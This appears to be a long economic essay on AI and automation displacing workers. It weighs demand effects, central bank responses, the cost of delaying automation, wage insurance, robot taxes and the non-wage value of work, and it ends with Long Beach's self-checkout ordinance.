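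Some employers are already rehiring. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports that 55% of employers regretted cutting jobs for AI, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of those layoffs, but by hiring abroad or at lower wages. If half of the displaced workers in the example returned at 80% of their old pay and the rest still recovered 30%, the average recovery would be 55% and the excess about 20 points. Hiring someone abroad would not restore the original worker's income.

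There is also a more general reason to expect people to find work. *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026) gives the example of Betty, who can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam, who can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up half a banana for each carrot she grows, while Adam gives up only a quarter, so it makes sense for Adam to grow carrots. Similarly, people could have useful work even if AI were better at everything. However, this doesn't show that the new work would pay as much as their old jobs, and the model depends on how much the new work pays.

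Falling wages also discourage automation, because firms save less by replacing a worker with a machine. If the wage in the original example fell from 1 to 0.60, firms would automate only 27.9% of tasks, but the joint optimum would fall to 9%. Workers who kept their jobs would earn 40% less.

### Whether other spending replaces theirs

Owners can spend the profits from automation. In the example, if they spent half their profits in the sector, automation would fall only to 63.6%, the same effect as giving all the profits to workers. The fall is small because the last tasks cost nearly as much to automate as they save, so they bring owners little extra profit to spend. But the money a firm pays for AI and its installation is also income, and the model leaves out what the people who receive it buy.

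In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cousin_it (2026) argues that spending does not have to come from people, because AI companies could buy energy and other goods from one another. That would protect the companies' sales but not the workers, and cousin_it expects such an economy to go badly for humans.

Lower prices are a bigger problem for the model. In its basic version, a machine produces exactly as much as the worker it replaces, so the sector's output doesn't change. When workers have less to spend, the price falls until firms have sold everything. Buyers gain the revenue that firms lose, but the model leaves out this gain. In an extension with more productive AI, Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare, which adds up money incomes, understates what people can buy. Firms may still automate more than is good for their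 profits, but society may lose less than the model suggests.

Lower prices might also create jobs. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects cheaper legal, accounting and consulting services to attract so many new customers that these fields employ more people, according to Fortune (2026). He compares this with nineteenth-century Britain, which burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. The model excludes this possibility because, in the model, spending in the sector depends on people's incomes, not on prices. But if AI halves the labour in a contract, law firms need to sell twice as many contracts just to keep the same staff.

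Other sectors can also keep the economy going. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht criticises a scenario by the research firm Citrini in which AI layoffs cause an economic collapse. He argues that Citrini generalises from a few software companies to an economy of 160 million workers, many of them in healthcare, construction and government. This is a good reason to doubt a general collapse, but the problem in the model can occur without one. A nurse's spending helps a software company's sales, but a displaced programmer's lost spending is replaced only if the nurse spends more because of the layoff or a hospital hires the programmer.

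### Can a central bank make up the difference?

Central banks can encourage spending by cutting interest rates. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies the effects of such cuts during rapid automation. In its model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital save much of their income. Automation moves income from workers to owners, so total spending falls even though the economy can produce more.

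In the paper's numerical example, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 57%, while automation eventually allows the economy to produce 10% more. Suppose the economy produced 100 before, of which workers received 60. If the central bank leaves the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged, output falls to about 93 and workers' income to about 53. If it keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises to 110 and workers' income to almost 63. Workers are still worse off at first, because their share falls before businesses have built enough new capital to raise output much.

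A central bank that adds more spending as layoffs rise can solve much of the problem in *The AI Layoff Trap*. A basic income adds the same amount however many people lose their jobs. If the central bank succeeds, a firm's next layoff no longer reduces total sales. Some sectors may still lose customers, and workers may still earn less. The case for a tax on automation then depends much more on protecting workers than on protecting firms' sales.

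Fornaro and Wolf point out two limits to this approach. First, employers want fewer workers as automation spreads, so keeping everyone employed requires wages to fall relative to prices. This happens through inflation, because employers rarely cut pay in cash terms. Second, spending may later be so weak that even an interest rate of zero is too high. They therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to employ and supports their incomes. They stress that they are not predicting a slump, and the numbers in their example are highly speculative.

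American profits do not yet show the damage that Falk and Tsoukalas describe. They suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper production would normally raise them. Christensen (2026), in *Kalecki is back from the dead*, estimates that corporate profits after tax have risen by 76% since the end of 2019, compared with 48% for GDP before adjusting for inflation. Workers' share of national income was 72.0% in the second quarter of 2026, almost four percentage points below its lowest level between 1963 and 2019. He attributes these changes to government deficits, tariffs, war and a change in the Federal Reserve's policy, not to AI.

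These figures are weak evidence against the theory. AI has not displaced workers on the scale the theory requires, and in the worked example firms earn $12,000 more than before even though they automate far too much. A proper test would compare firms' profits with what they would have earned with less automation, which nobody can observe directly.

### One grocery chain

The imaginary shop with self-checkout saved $3,200 a week in cashiers' wages and had $1,200 left after extra shrink. If the displaced cashiers recovered none of their pay and had spent a tenth of it on groceries, grocers would lose $320 of sales a week. They would also buy less stock, so at 25 cents of profit per dollar of sales, they would lose $80 in profit. If the shop belonged to a chain with a tenth of the market, its rivals would bear $72 of that loss.

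If the chain were charged that $72, it would still keep $1,128 of its $1,200, so the charge would rarely change its decision. Other local businesses could lose more, up to $2,880 in sales a week, which might matter to a café in a small town. That loss would shrink as the cashiers found work, and the shop's owners and customers might spend some of their gains at local businesses.

The national effect is also tiny. A full-time cashier on the median wage earns about $33,000 a year. If self-checkout had removed 150,000 full-time jobs since 2019, the lost wages would be about $5 billion a year, less than 0.02% of American output, which Albrecht puts at $28 trillion. Even if every cashier's job disappeared, the lost wages would equal only about 0.4% of output.

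Shops may still feel they have to install the machines because their competitors have them. But that pressure comes mainly from competitors' lower costs and would exist even if every displaced cashier found an equally good job the next day.

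## What does slower adoption cost, and would compensating workers be better?

Slowing a technology that greatly raises productivity is expensive, and in principle the money lost could fully compensate displaced workers. In practice, American support programmes don't reach many of them. In economic theory, the case is mostly for letting firms automate and sharing out the income, but there are also some reasons for a small, temporary tax on machines.

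### The price of a ten-year delay

Suppose automation would raise a country's output by 7%, and a law makes the whole gain arrive ten years late. If the country otherwise produces 100 a year, it loses 7 a year for ten years. Economists discount later losses, and Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, call a 4% real interest rate a standard choice. At that rate, the present value of the loss is:

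*7 × (1 − 1.04^−10) ÷ 0.04 = 56.8*

The delay costs about 57% of one year's output. For an economy of $28 trillion, like the American one, that is about $16 trillion.

Most proposals are milder than this. The best policy in Beraja and Zorzi's model, for example, postpones the halfway point of automation by six years. The table shows the cost of delaying the same 7% gain for shorter periods, as a percentage of one year's output.

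| Delay | Discount rate 2% | Discount rate 4% | Discount rate 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13.6 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| 6 years | 39.2 | 36.7 | 33.4 |
| 10 years | 62.9 | 56.8 | 49.2 |

The cost of delay depends much more on the size of the gain than on the discount rate. *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* (Chao, 2026) cites an estimate that generative AI will add 1.5% to American output by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055. Getting a 1.5% gain ten years late would cost about 12% of one year's output. More capable AI could make the cost far higher.

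Delaying so-so automation costs the least. In the imaginary shop, delaying self-checkout would cost the owner at most $1,200 a week and let the cashiers keep $3,200 a week in wages.

### What customers and patients go without

Some of the lost output would have reached people as lower prices or better services. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* points to medical advances, translation and engineering, all of which would become more expensive if governments taxed the computing power behind AI. Chao gives the example of San Jose, California, where AI helps buses get green lights and has cut journey times by 20%. Delay matters most in medicine, because a patient who dies before a better treatment arrives can't benefit from it.

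A law that slowed only the replacement of workers might leave many of these uses alone. But *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026), a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in the Miami Herald, argues that such a law would be hard to write. Most jobs combine several tasks, so a machine that takes over one often helps the worker with the rest. The same X-ray-reading software could give radiologists at one hospital more time with patients and let another hospital employ fewer radiologists.

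A tax on all AI computing doesn't make this distinction. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whom the Reason Foundation quotes, say it would be "like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". They distinguish it from a tax on AI services sold to consumers, which would not make AI more expensive for firms to use in production.

Bloomberg's editorial compares slowing AI to delaying electrification in the 1880s. But it also predicts that AI will spread extraordinarily fast and abruptly change the demand for labour. If so, the comparison is weaker, because workers would have less time to adjust to AI than they had to electricity.

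### Competitors at home and abroad

A country that slows AI adoption could also lose business. Reason's *Democrats Are Proposing a 'Robot Tax' To Save Jobs From AI*, which responds to a plan from Senate Democrats, warns that foreign companies would keep using AI to improve quality and cut prices. American firms might then lay people off because of lost customers rather than automation.

This is a serious problem for work that customers can easily buy from abroad. If an American call centre has to pay $20 for an hour of work that a foreign rival's AI does for $5, its clients may switch to the rival, and the American staff lose their jobs to AI anyway. The argument hardly applies to supermarkets, hospitals, restaurants and builders, because they face little foreign competition.

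A second complaint is that slowing automation protects existing businesses. Reason argues that new AI companies depend on established firms as customers and would struggle if the government fined those firms for automating. The effect depends largely on how the rule is designed. A tax on every machine would treat old and new businesses alike, but a limit that exempts machines already in use would favor shops that installed self-checkout early. Professions can also gain from delay. Bloomberg's editorial predicts that AI will help nurse practitioners do work once limited to doctors, and urges governments to relax the licensing rules that restrict them. Keeping those rules would protect doctors' incomes but leave patients worse off.

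Reason adds that protected workers would not learn to use AI and would later struggle to find other jobs. That risk is real for a 30-year-old office clerk but much smaller for someone who plans to retire in three years. Reason also says AI will become the cheaper choice with or without a tax. If that is right, a modest tax would not keep many workers or firms away from AI for long, so the damage would be smaller than Reason suggests.

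Some supporters of a tax accept that it would slow adoption. The American Prospect's *Tax AI, Create Jobs* calls this "a feature as much as a bug". The article proposes spending the revenue on creating jobs and adjusting the tax rate so that new jobs keep pace with losses. American regulators already adjust a telephone fee every quarter to raise enough for subsidised phone service. But this argument does not estimate how much customers and patients lose by waiting.

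### Could the winners pay the losers?

If automation raises a country's total income, the winners gain more than the losers lose, so the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off.

In Levy Yeyati's main case, machines eventually take over 35% of the work. Suppose this displaced 56 million of America's 160 million workers, and each lost $10,000 a year. Compensating them all in full at the same time would cost $560 billion a year, or 2% of output, out of a gain of 7%.

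Delaying the same gain by ten years would cost $16 trillion, or about $284,000 for each displaced worker. A worker who loses $15,000 a year for twenty years loses about $204,000 in present value at a 4% discount rate. The delay would prevent only part of that loss, because most of the jobs would still disappear eventually.

This calculation leaves out some costs of compensation. Taxes discourage some work and investment, and officials have to find out who lost money and how much. Congress would also have to approve the payments, but it would have to pass a law to slow automation too.

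### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* proposed covering half the loss for two years, up to $10,000 a year, for full-time workers who had permanently lost their jobs. It estimated the cost at $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per American worker. The cost would be higher if AI displaced many more people than offshoring did.

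Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* recommends federal wage insurance, especially for older workers, and gives the example of a 56-year-old who finds a new job at much lower pay. Suppose this person's annual pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000. The Brookings plan would pay $7,500 a year for two years, or $15,000 in total. If the worker kept losing $15,000 a year for six years, the insurance would cover one-sixth of the $90,000 loss.

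Unlike unemployment benefit, wage insurance pays people only once they have found work, which gives them a reason to take a job sooner. But this condition also makes it a poor fit for many cashiers, because low-paid workers mostly lose hours, not hourly pay. The Brookings plan would also exclude anyone who had worked part-time, as most American cashiers do.

People who disagree about much else support wage insurance. The Economist has called for a public scheme like Denmark's, according to The Sling, which is critical of the magazine's politics. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insurance for workers displaced by AI. The Carnegie Endowment recommends pilot schemes to test whether wage insurance gets people back to work faster, before governments spend large sums on it.

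### Unemployment benefits and retraining

Unemployment insurance helps people who have not found another job. But almost 75% of Americans who might have been eligible did not apply, according to a 2022 government report cited in Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Many were unsure of the rules, and the complicated application put others off. The insurance also does not help a school-leaver who would have become a cashier if shops had not stopped hiring.

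Third Way wants a nationwide minimum benefit, wider eligibility and payments that last longer when layoffs rise. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* also favours improving the general system over creating a special one for people displaced by AI. A general system avoids having to decide whether AI, a recession or bad management caused a layoff, but it costs more because it covers all three.

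Opponents point to the pandemic, when a temporary US programme covered self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out. AEI's *Dem Policymakers Plan to Exploit AI Job Fears* reports that 36% of the programme's payments were improper, and that this and other temporary programmes lost more than $200 billion to fraud and error. States had to set up the programme in a hurry, so a permanent one could probably do better. But it would still be difficult to check how much income someone without an employer had lost.

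Another worry is that generous benefits discourage people from working. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Marinescu (2025) says that research has generally found this effect to be limited, and that it matters less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy. She favours insurance that helps people move to new work if AI raises unemployment only briefly, but would put more emphasis on a guaranteed income if it leaves many people permanently without jobs.

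The economist Edwards (2026) considers health insurance a bigger obstacle than any of this. Many Americans get insurance through their employer. When they lose their job, they can often keep the insurance only by paying the employer's share as well as their own. A benefit that replaces half of someone's wage may therefore leave them unable to afford a doctor. Edwards also suggests offering unemployed people public jobs, such as work on the census, as an alternative to benefits.

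Retraining has a discouraging record. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition* that earlier programmes did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else. Evidence from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which the United States began in 1962 for workers harmed by imports, gives their argument some support. Participants often found work more slowly than displaced workers who did not take part. But this comparison may make the programme look worse than it is, because people in training are not looking for a job full-time, and workers with the worst prospects may be the most likely to enrol.

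Even good training courses can't help if there are too few jobs for the people who finish them. The American Prospect compares funding only training during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic".

Private funding is tiny compared with the problem. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who opposes both slowing AI and a universal basic income, has raised $500 million to help workers move to new jobs, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. That is about $82 for each of the 6.1 million Americans who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt.

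Governments can also help people find work without having to trace who lost a job to a machine. Bloomberg's editorial suggests larger tax credits for low-paid workers, which would raise the demand for labour, and tax breaks for training. The AI company Anthropic says it wants to "buy time" by making the economy more flexible and resilient. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preferring this to slower adoption.

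### Tax the machine or redistribute the income?

In 1971, the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that under certain conditions a government should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods, even if its other taxes discourage work. Robots are one such good, so under those conditions the government should let firms produce as efficiently as they can and then share out the results through taxes on people's incomes and spending.

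One of those conditions is that the government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates, even when they earn the same income. In practice, the government knows what people earn but not what they could have earned. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) studies what the government should do without that information. In the paper's model, robots replace routine workers and make all other workers more productive.

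Suppose routine workers earn $20 an hour and other workers earn $40. A routine worker earns $800 in a 40-hour week, but a better-paid worker can earn that much in 20 hours. If the government pays a generous benefit to everyone who earns $800 a week, some of the better-paid workers will cut their hours to collect it.

A tax on robots narrows the wage gap, perhaps to $22 and $38 an hour. The better-paid worker now needs about 23 hours to earn what a routine worker earns in 40, so cutting hours is less tempting. The government can then give routine workers more without losing as much work from everyone else.

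In the 2020 draft of *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, the best robot tax is small and temporary. It is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. The American tax system already taxed robots at an effective rate of about 1.8%, so the recommended rate is barely higher than that from 2028 and lower from 2038. The recommended tax reaches zero once today's routine workers have retired. Later generations can choose a different occupation before they start work, and generous support for routine jobs would give them less reason to.

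A government might not keep its promise to end the tax. In every later decade, some routine workers will be too old to change occupation, and a government that wants to help them will be tempted to tax robots again. Guerreiro and colleagues' plan works only if people believe that the government won't do so.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) reaches a similar result without modelling how robots do each task. Its tax formula depends mainly on how robots affect wages at each level of pay and on robots' share of the economy. If two technologies change wages equally, the one with the larger share should face the lower tax, because taxing it disrupts more production.

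MIT's *Should we tax robots?* gives a final estimate for the tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. An April 2022 draft put it at 3.78% to 6.42%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even a 3.7% tax would hardly slow adoption. It would add $2,960 to the $80,000 cost of self-checkout in the imaginary shop, which would then recover its money in about 69 weeks instead of 67.

In a simple version of Costinot and Werning's model, the best tax on robots falls as robots improve, even though inequality rises. Growing inequality alone therefore doesn't justify raising the tax. An earlier version of the paper also found that technological progress is always welcome when the government sets its taxes well.

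These estimates are for robots and other machines that replace routine work, and AI may be different. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) notes that earlier automation widened the pay gap between routine and non-routine workers, while AI seems to narrow it. In the paper's model, a tax on AI becomes worthwhile only when people in cognitive jobs, such as analysts, start to consider switching to manual work, which the paper suggests could happen soon.

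### What workers would vote for

Atolia and colleagues ask what workers would choose if they had a majority and could vote themselves a share of the gains. In their model, workers own no capital and spend all their income, while entrepreneurs own the machines. The workers vote for a long-run tax of about 45% on income from capital and use some of the money to pay themselves a basic income.

When automation begins, the workers temporarily lower that tax. Entrepreneurs then build up capital faster, which raises wages and later the basic income. The workers also reject any extra tax on the machines that replace them, because they receive whatever the economy gains from using its existing capital more efficiently.

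Temporarily lowering the tax helps workers only slightly, because they give up some of their basic income in the early years. Automation makes them 26.2% better off with the cut and 25.5% without it. For entrepreneurs, the cut raises the gain from 44% to 66%.

The result depends on the assumptions that all workers are identical, that they can move freely between tasks, and that the government pays them a share of the gains. Together, these remove most of the harm to displaced workers. A 56-year-old secretary who can't find another job might vote very differently, and Atolia and colleagues acknowledge that the result might not hold without these assumptions.

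### Slowing and insurance together

Compensation and delay can also work together. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, slowing automation helps slightly even when people already receive unemployment benefits. The gain depends on how much those benefits leave uncovered, so longer benefits that reached more people would make delay less valuable.

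## Is a job worth keeping if a machine could do it?

Compensation can replace a lost wage, but there is good evidence that work can also improve people's lives in ways that money alone doesn't. However, this is a better argument for making sure that everyone has some work than for preventing machines from doing any particular task.

### The candlemakers' petition

The best-known objection to protecting jobs is a satire by the French economist Frédéric Bastiat. In *The Petition of the Manufacturers of Candles*, from October 1845, candlemakers ask parliament to protect them from a foreign competitor, the sun, which sells light at an astonishingly low price. They want a law that makes everyone close their windows, shutters and skylights. They argue that people would then burn more tallow and oil, so farmers would raise more cattle and plant more olive trees, and thousands of ships would go out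 to hunt whales.

The law would create this work, but people would have to pay for light they used to get for free. The same reasoning could justify any other waste that needs labour.

Bastiat was attacking tariffs, but in *Economic Sophisms* he applied the argument to machines. If someone invents a machine that makes barrels, a politician who wants to protect barrel-makers should ban it. Bastiat called this way of thinking "Sisyphism", after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth must push a boulder uphill for ever. One of his examples was iron, which France could get from England for eight days' labour. French trade restrictions raised that to sixteen days for the same amount of iron.

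A ban on self-checkout has the same problem if its only purpose is to preserve jobs. By that reasoning, the law should also ban barcode scanners, because they save cashiers' time. It should even stop customers from taking goods off the shelves, so that clerks have to fetch everything, as they did before Piggly Wiggly introduced self-service.

However, self-checkout may fail Bastiat's own test. He measured progress by how much people get for their effort, and customers' effort counts too. In the imaginary shop, if checking out takes each customer a minute longer, keeping the cashiers would save labour overall. If shorter queues save each customer a minute instead, Bastiat's objection applies in full.

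### Protection that ends

Bastiat's objection is strong against permanent protection but much weaker against slowing a machine's adoption for a few years to reduce the harm to workers, because the case for such a delay is temporary.

Bastiat saw little need for such a delay because he believed labour "never remains unemployed". He argued that barrel-makers who lose their work turn to something else, and the goods that used to pay for barrel-making can pay for the new work. The long-serving factory workers in Pennsylvania and the older telephone operators did not recover so easily.

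The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, used a farmer to show how a profitable improvement can hurt workers. The farmer pays his workers 2,000 measures of corn a year and they grow 2,400, so his profit is 400. He then spends half his corn on improving the land, after which he needs only half as many workers. If the remaining workers grow 1,500 measures and he pays them 1,000, his profit rises to 500. But the country gets 900 fewer measures of corn a year, and half the workers have lost their jobs.

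The example assumes that employers pay wages out of capital they have already saved, an idea economists later abandoned. Mill thought such losses were rare, because improvements usually arrived gradually and benefited workers in the end. But if machines ever spread fast enough to reduce the funds for employing people, he wanted legislators to slow their spread. He also thought governments had a duty to the workers who lost their jobs, even when total employment did not fall.

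Adam Smith gave similar advice about tariffs in *The Wealth of Nations*. He wrote that where a protected industry employed many people, humanity might require restoring free trade "only by slow gradations". He expected less disruption than most people feared. Britain had discharged more than 100,000 soldiers and sailors after a recent war, and most had found other work without much trouble.

Smith also warned against creating new protections, because they are hard to remove. His advice therefore supports slowly ending an old restriction more clearly than introducing a new one, even one meant to be temporary.

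### What people get from a job besides pay

In the 1930s, the psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town whose only large factory had closed. One woman told them she longed to go back, and "not only for the money". Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people structure to their day, activity, contact with others, a shared purpose and recognition.

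Unemployed people tend to be less happy than people with jobs. But people who are already depressed may be more likely to lose a job, and some of the unhappiness comes from having less money. To separate the value of work from the value of pay, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, described in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). The researchers randomly chose some refugees to do paid work for two months, walking around their part of the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. Others received the same money without the job, and a third group received only a small fee for answering surveys.

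Work raised wellbeing by 0.21 points on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction and similar measures. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Depression fell more among the workers than in a separate trial of a year-long mental health programme for Rohingya refugees. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

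This is strong evidence that work can matter for its own sake, but the refugees had unusually little else to do. They could not legally take formal jobs in Bangladesh, only 11% had worked in the previous month, and they spent an average of eight hours a day on things like napping or sitting idle. Someone who loses a supermarket job in Ohio may have a family to look after, friends to see and other jobs to apply for. Hussam and colleagues warn against assuming the result holds elsewhere. They also found little sign that the benefit came from social contact or from serving the community, though workers did feel more valuable to their families.

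*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) provides evidence from a rich country. From 2020 to 2024, the municipality that includes Marienthal offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most of the jobs were with a social enterprise that carried out local projects. Kasy and Lehner randomly assigned participants to an earlier or later start and compared the two groups before the later one began. Those already working had more structure in their day, more social contact and a greater sense of purpose and recognition. Their physical health showed little or no change.

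The first group had only 62 people, and part of the benefit may have come from their higher incomes. But later surveys found that most of the gains lasted. INET Oxford had forecast in a briefing that a year in the programme would cost €29,841 per person, about the same as a year of unemployment benefits, but the employment service's spending temporarily rose by 28%. Participants' incomes rose by as much.

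### Would a job kept by law have the same value?

The Austrian jobs were voluntary, and officials designed them to be meaningful and to suit the participants. A ban on self-checkout would instead keep people doing a task they know a machine could do. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) found that most workers want their job to be useful to society and suffer when they think it isn't. The paper also examines strict job-protection laws as one possible cause of useless jobs.

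People's Policy Project's *Only 1 in 3 Americans Work Full Time* (2018) makes a related criticism of job guarantees. It argues that the government can only guarantee jobs that society could do without, and that an unpleasant one might make someone less happy than a decent unemployment benefit would. The philosopher Arneson (1990) defends guaranteed jobs against the claim that people can't respect themselves unless they earn their living in the market.

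But a job can be useful even if a machine could do it. A cashier protected by a ban still saves customers from scanning their own shopping. A clerk who retypes forms that software has already processed helps no one, and is much more likely to find the job pointless. The non-wage value of work is therefore a stronger reason to protect cashiers than to protect many office jobs that AI could do.

Cashiers don't seem especially attached to scanning itself. In *Pseudo-Automation*, some cashiers welcomed having more time for other tasks, while others worried about losing hours. If a shop moved its cashiers to other tasks and kept their hours the same, they might keep most of what they value about the job, and some would prefer the new work.

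Some customers need a cashier more than others. A person who can't see the screen or lift heavy shopping may be unable to use the machine alone. For an older person who lives alone, the cashier may be one of the few people they speak to that day. The shop has little reason to count that conversation unless the customer would shop elsewhere without it.

A shop can serve these customers without keeping every staffed till. If the imaginary shop staffed one extra till for four hours each weekday, it would spend $400 of the $1,200 a week it gains from self-checkout. Attendants could also scan shopping for people who need help, as long as they weren't watching too many machines.

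### A three-day week for everyone

If machines reduce the total amount of work, people could share what remains. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok points out that 40% unemployment and a three-day week involve the same number of working hours. Because the first sounds catastrophic and the second wonderful, he concludes that the distribution of work is what matters. He suggests an "AI dividend" and more public holidays.

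Suppose a company has 100 employees who work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, and AI reduces the work from 4,000 hours a week to 2,400. The table shows three ways to divide the remaining hours.

| | 60 people work 40 hours | 100 people work 24 hours at the old hourly rate | 100 people work 24 hours for the old weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $20 | $20 | $33.33 |
| Weekly pay | $800 for 60 people, nothing for 40 | $480 each | $800 each |
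| Total wages | $48,000 | $48,000 | $80,000 |

The last column is the most appealing option, but it costs the company as much in wages as before, leaving no savings to pay for the AI. Unless the company can sell more, somebody else has to provide the money. Keeping the old hourly rate instead would cut everyone's pay by 40%.

Employers also have reasons to prefer the first column. Each employee needs training and supervision, and in the United States often gets health insurance through the job. If these cost $150 a week per person, keeping all 100 people costs $6,000 a week more than keeping 60.

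Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* that executives are using the time AI saves to produce more. So far, many employers seem to be choosing this over layoffs or shorter hours. Michael Manos, technology chief of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, said AI had cut eight hours of work to two, but that "now I can get 20 hours of work". If customers buy the extra output, there may be no shortage of work to share.

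Tabarrok's best evidence is that working hours have fallen a lot before. Americans worked nearly 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and work about 1,800 now, without a matching rise in unemployment. But hours fell by only about a third of one per cent a year, and output per hour rose greatly over the same period, so pay could rise as hours fell. To move from a five-day week to a three-day week through public holidays alone, a government would have to create 104 of them.

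Sharing hours is also difficult when AI replaces some occupations and not others. If AI replaces clerks but not nurses, giving nurses a three-day week leaves hospitals short of nurses and does little for the clerks. Sharing hours works best among people who can do each other's jobs, such as the cashiers in one supermarket. A union or a law could make their employer cut everyone's hours before dismissing anyone.

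The refugee experiment gives another reason to share work. The job took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, and still improved people's wellbeing considerably. If most of the non-wage benefit comes from the first few hours, 100 people working 24 hours a week would get much more of it than 60 people working 40 hours. Cash payments to the 40 people without jobs might not make up the difference.

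### Does refusing self-checkout save a job?

Some shoppers avoid self-checkout to protect cashiers. According to the consumer technology site MakeUseOf, one person's refusal has little effect, but shops would soon remove the machines if everyone refused.

A shopper who chooses a cashier over self-checkout usually changes nothing, but on average the choice creates a little paid work. Suppose a cashier serves 25 customers an hour and a shop adds a four-hour shift whenever 100 more customers a week use the staffed tills. A shopper who switches to a cashier for one trip a week has a one in 100 chance of triggering the extra shift, so the switch creates an average of 2.4 minutes of paid work a week.

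Real shops probably respond less than this. In the South Korean shops, the number of cashiers fell by only about a quarter as much, in percentage terms, as transactions at staffed tills. If shops respond just as weakly when customers return to the tills, each returning shopper creates about 36 seconds of work a week, or half an hour a year. It would take 4,000 of them to create one full-time job. If each queued for five extra minutes per trip, they would spend more than four hours a year queuing to create that half-hour of work.

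If head office gives a shop a fixed number of staff hours, one shopper choosing the cashier over self-checkout can't add to them. The manager may move someone from the shelves to the till, or the queue may get longer and make the cashier's day harder. The choice matters more if the manager watches the queues and can call in extra staff, or if the chain is still deciding whether to install machines.

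Far more customers would have to refuse self-checkout to get rid of machines that are already installed. The imaginary shop gains about 12 cents from each self-checkout basket. If its $80,000 machines last five years, they cost about $308 a week, which roughly 2,600 baskets would cover. The shop would have a financial reason not to replace them only if about three-quarters of the 10,000 customers who use them each week refused. That is unlikely when so many shoppers prefer self-checkout. Complaining may work better, as it seems to have done at Booths.

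## What happened where laws kept people at the till or the petrol pump?

Oregon banned drivers from filling their own tanks for decades, and New Jersey's ban is even older. These laws kept thousands of people in work and cost drivers a few cents a gallon. Laws on self-checkout are much newer. Long Beach, California, passed the first one, and most of the shops in a city survey closed their self-checkout machines in response to the law. Nobody appears to have counted the jobs or hours of work that resulted.

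### The Long Beach ordinance

Long Beach's ordinance took effect on 21 September 2025. According to the law firm Seyfarth, it covers drugstores, food shops larger than 15,000 square feet, and other shops larger than 85,000 square feet that use at least a tenth of their floor for food. The Long Beach Post puts the number of affected shops at about 19. LAist's *Long Beach is first city in the nation to impose new check-out* lists the main rules for a shop that offers self-checkout:

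- It must assign one employee to every three machines.
- It must open a staffed till before it opens any machine.
- It must limit self-checkout to 15 items.
- It must not let customers use the machines for goods that require proof of age or that the shop keeps locked up.

The employee who watches the machines can't have other duties that interfere. If a shop breaks the rules, customers and employees can sue it, and a court can award up to $1,000 per employee for each day the problem continues, plus legal costs. The city manager had recommended private lawsuits because city enforcement would have required three to five more staff and $500,000 to $1 million.

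The council's stated aim was to reduce theft, not to save jobs. Research on stock losses gives this rationale some support, but Modica (2025), in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up*, told the council that the city had no data linking theft in Long Beach to self-checkout. Shoplifting had risen from 1,705 cases in 2023 to 2,519 in 2024, but the count for the first months of 2025 was 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

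There was a legal reason to emphasise theft. Californian cities can regulate businesses to protect health, safety and welfare, and Modica advised the council to look for facts that connected the ordinance to public safety. The jobs argument had also failed the year before, when a similar state bill, SB 1446, did not pass. The UFCW, the grocery workers' union, had backed that bill largely because self-checkout reduces the need for staff.

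Shop owners suspected that the real purpose of Long Beach's rules was to make them hire more union members. The union's local branch has been fairly open about its concern for jobs. When nearby Santa Ana considered the same rules, the branch's president said self-checkout was spreading "not to improve service, but to cut jobs", according to UFCW Local 324's *Workers and Community Testify in Support of Santa Ana Self-Checkout Regulation Ordinance* (2026).

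### Why shops closed their machines

The supermarket chain Vons closed self-checkout at all four of its Long Beach shops soon after the ordinance passed. On its signs, Vons attributed the closures to the rule on locked goods, not the staffing ratio. Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association told the Long Beach Post that the machines had to recognise which goods were locked up, and this varies between shops. One shop may lock up razor blades that another leaves on the shelf.

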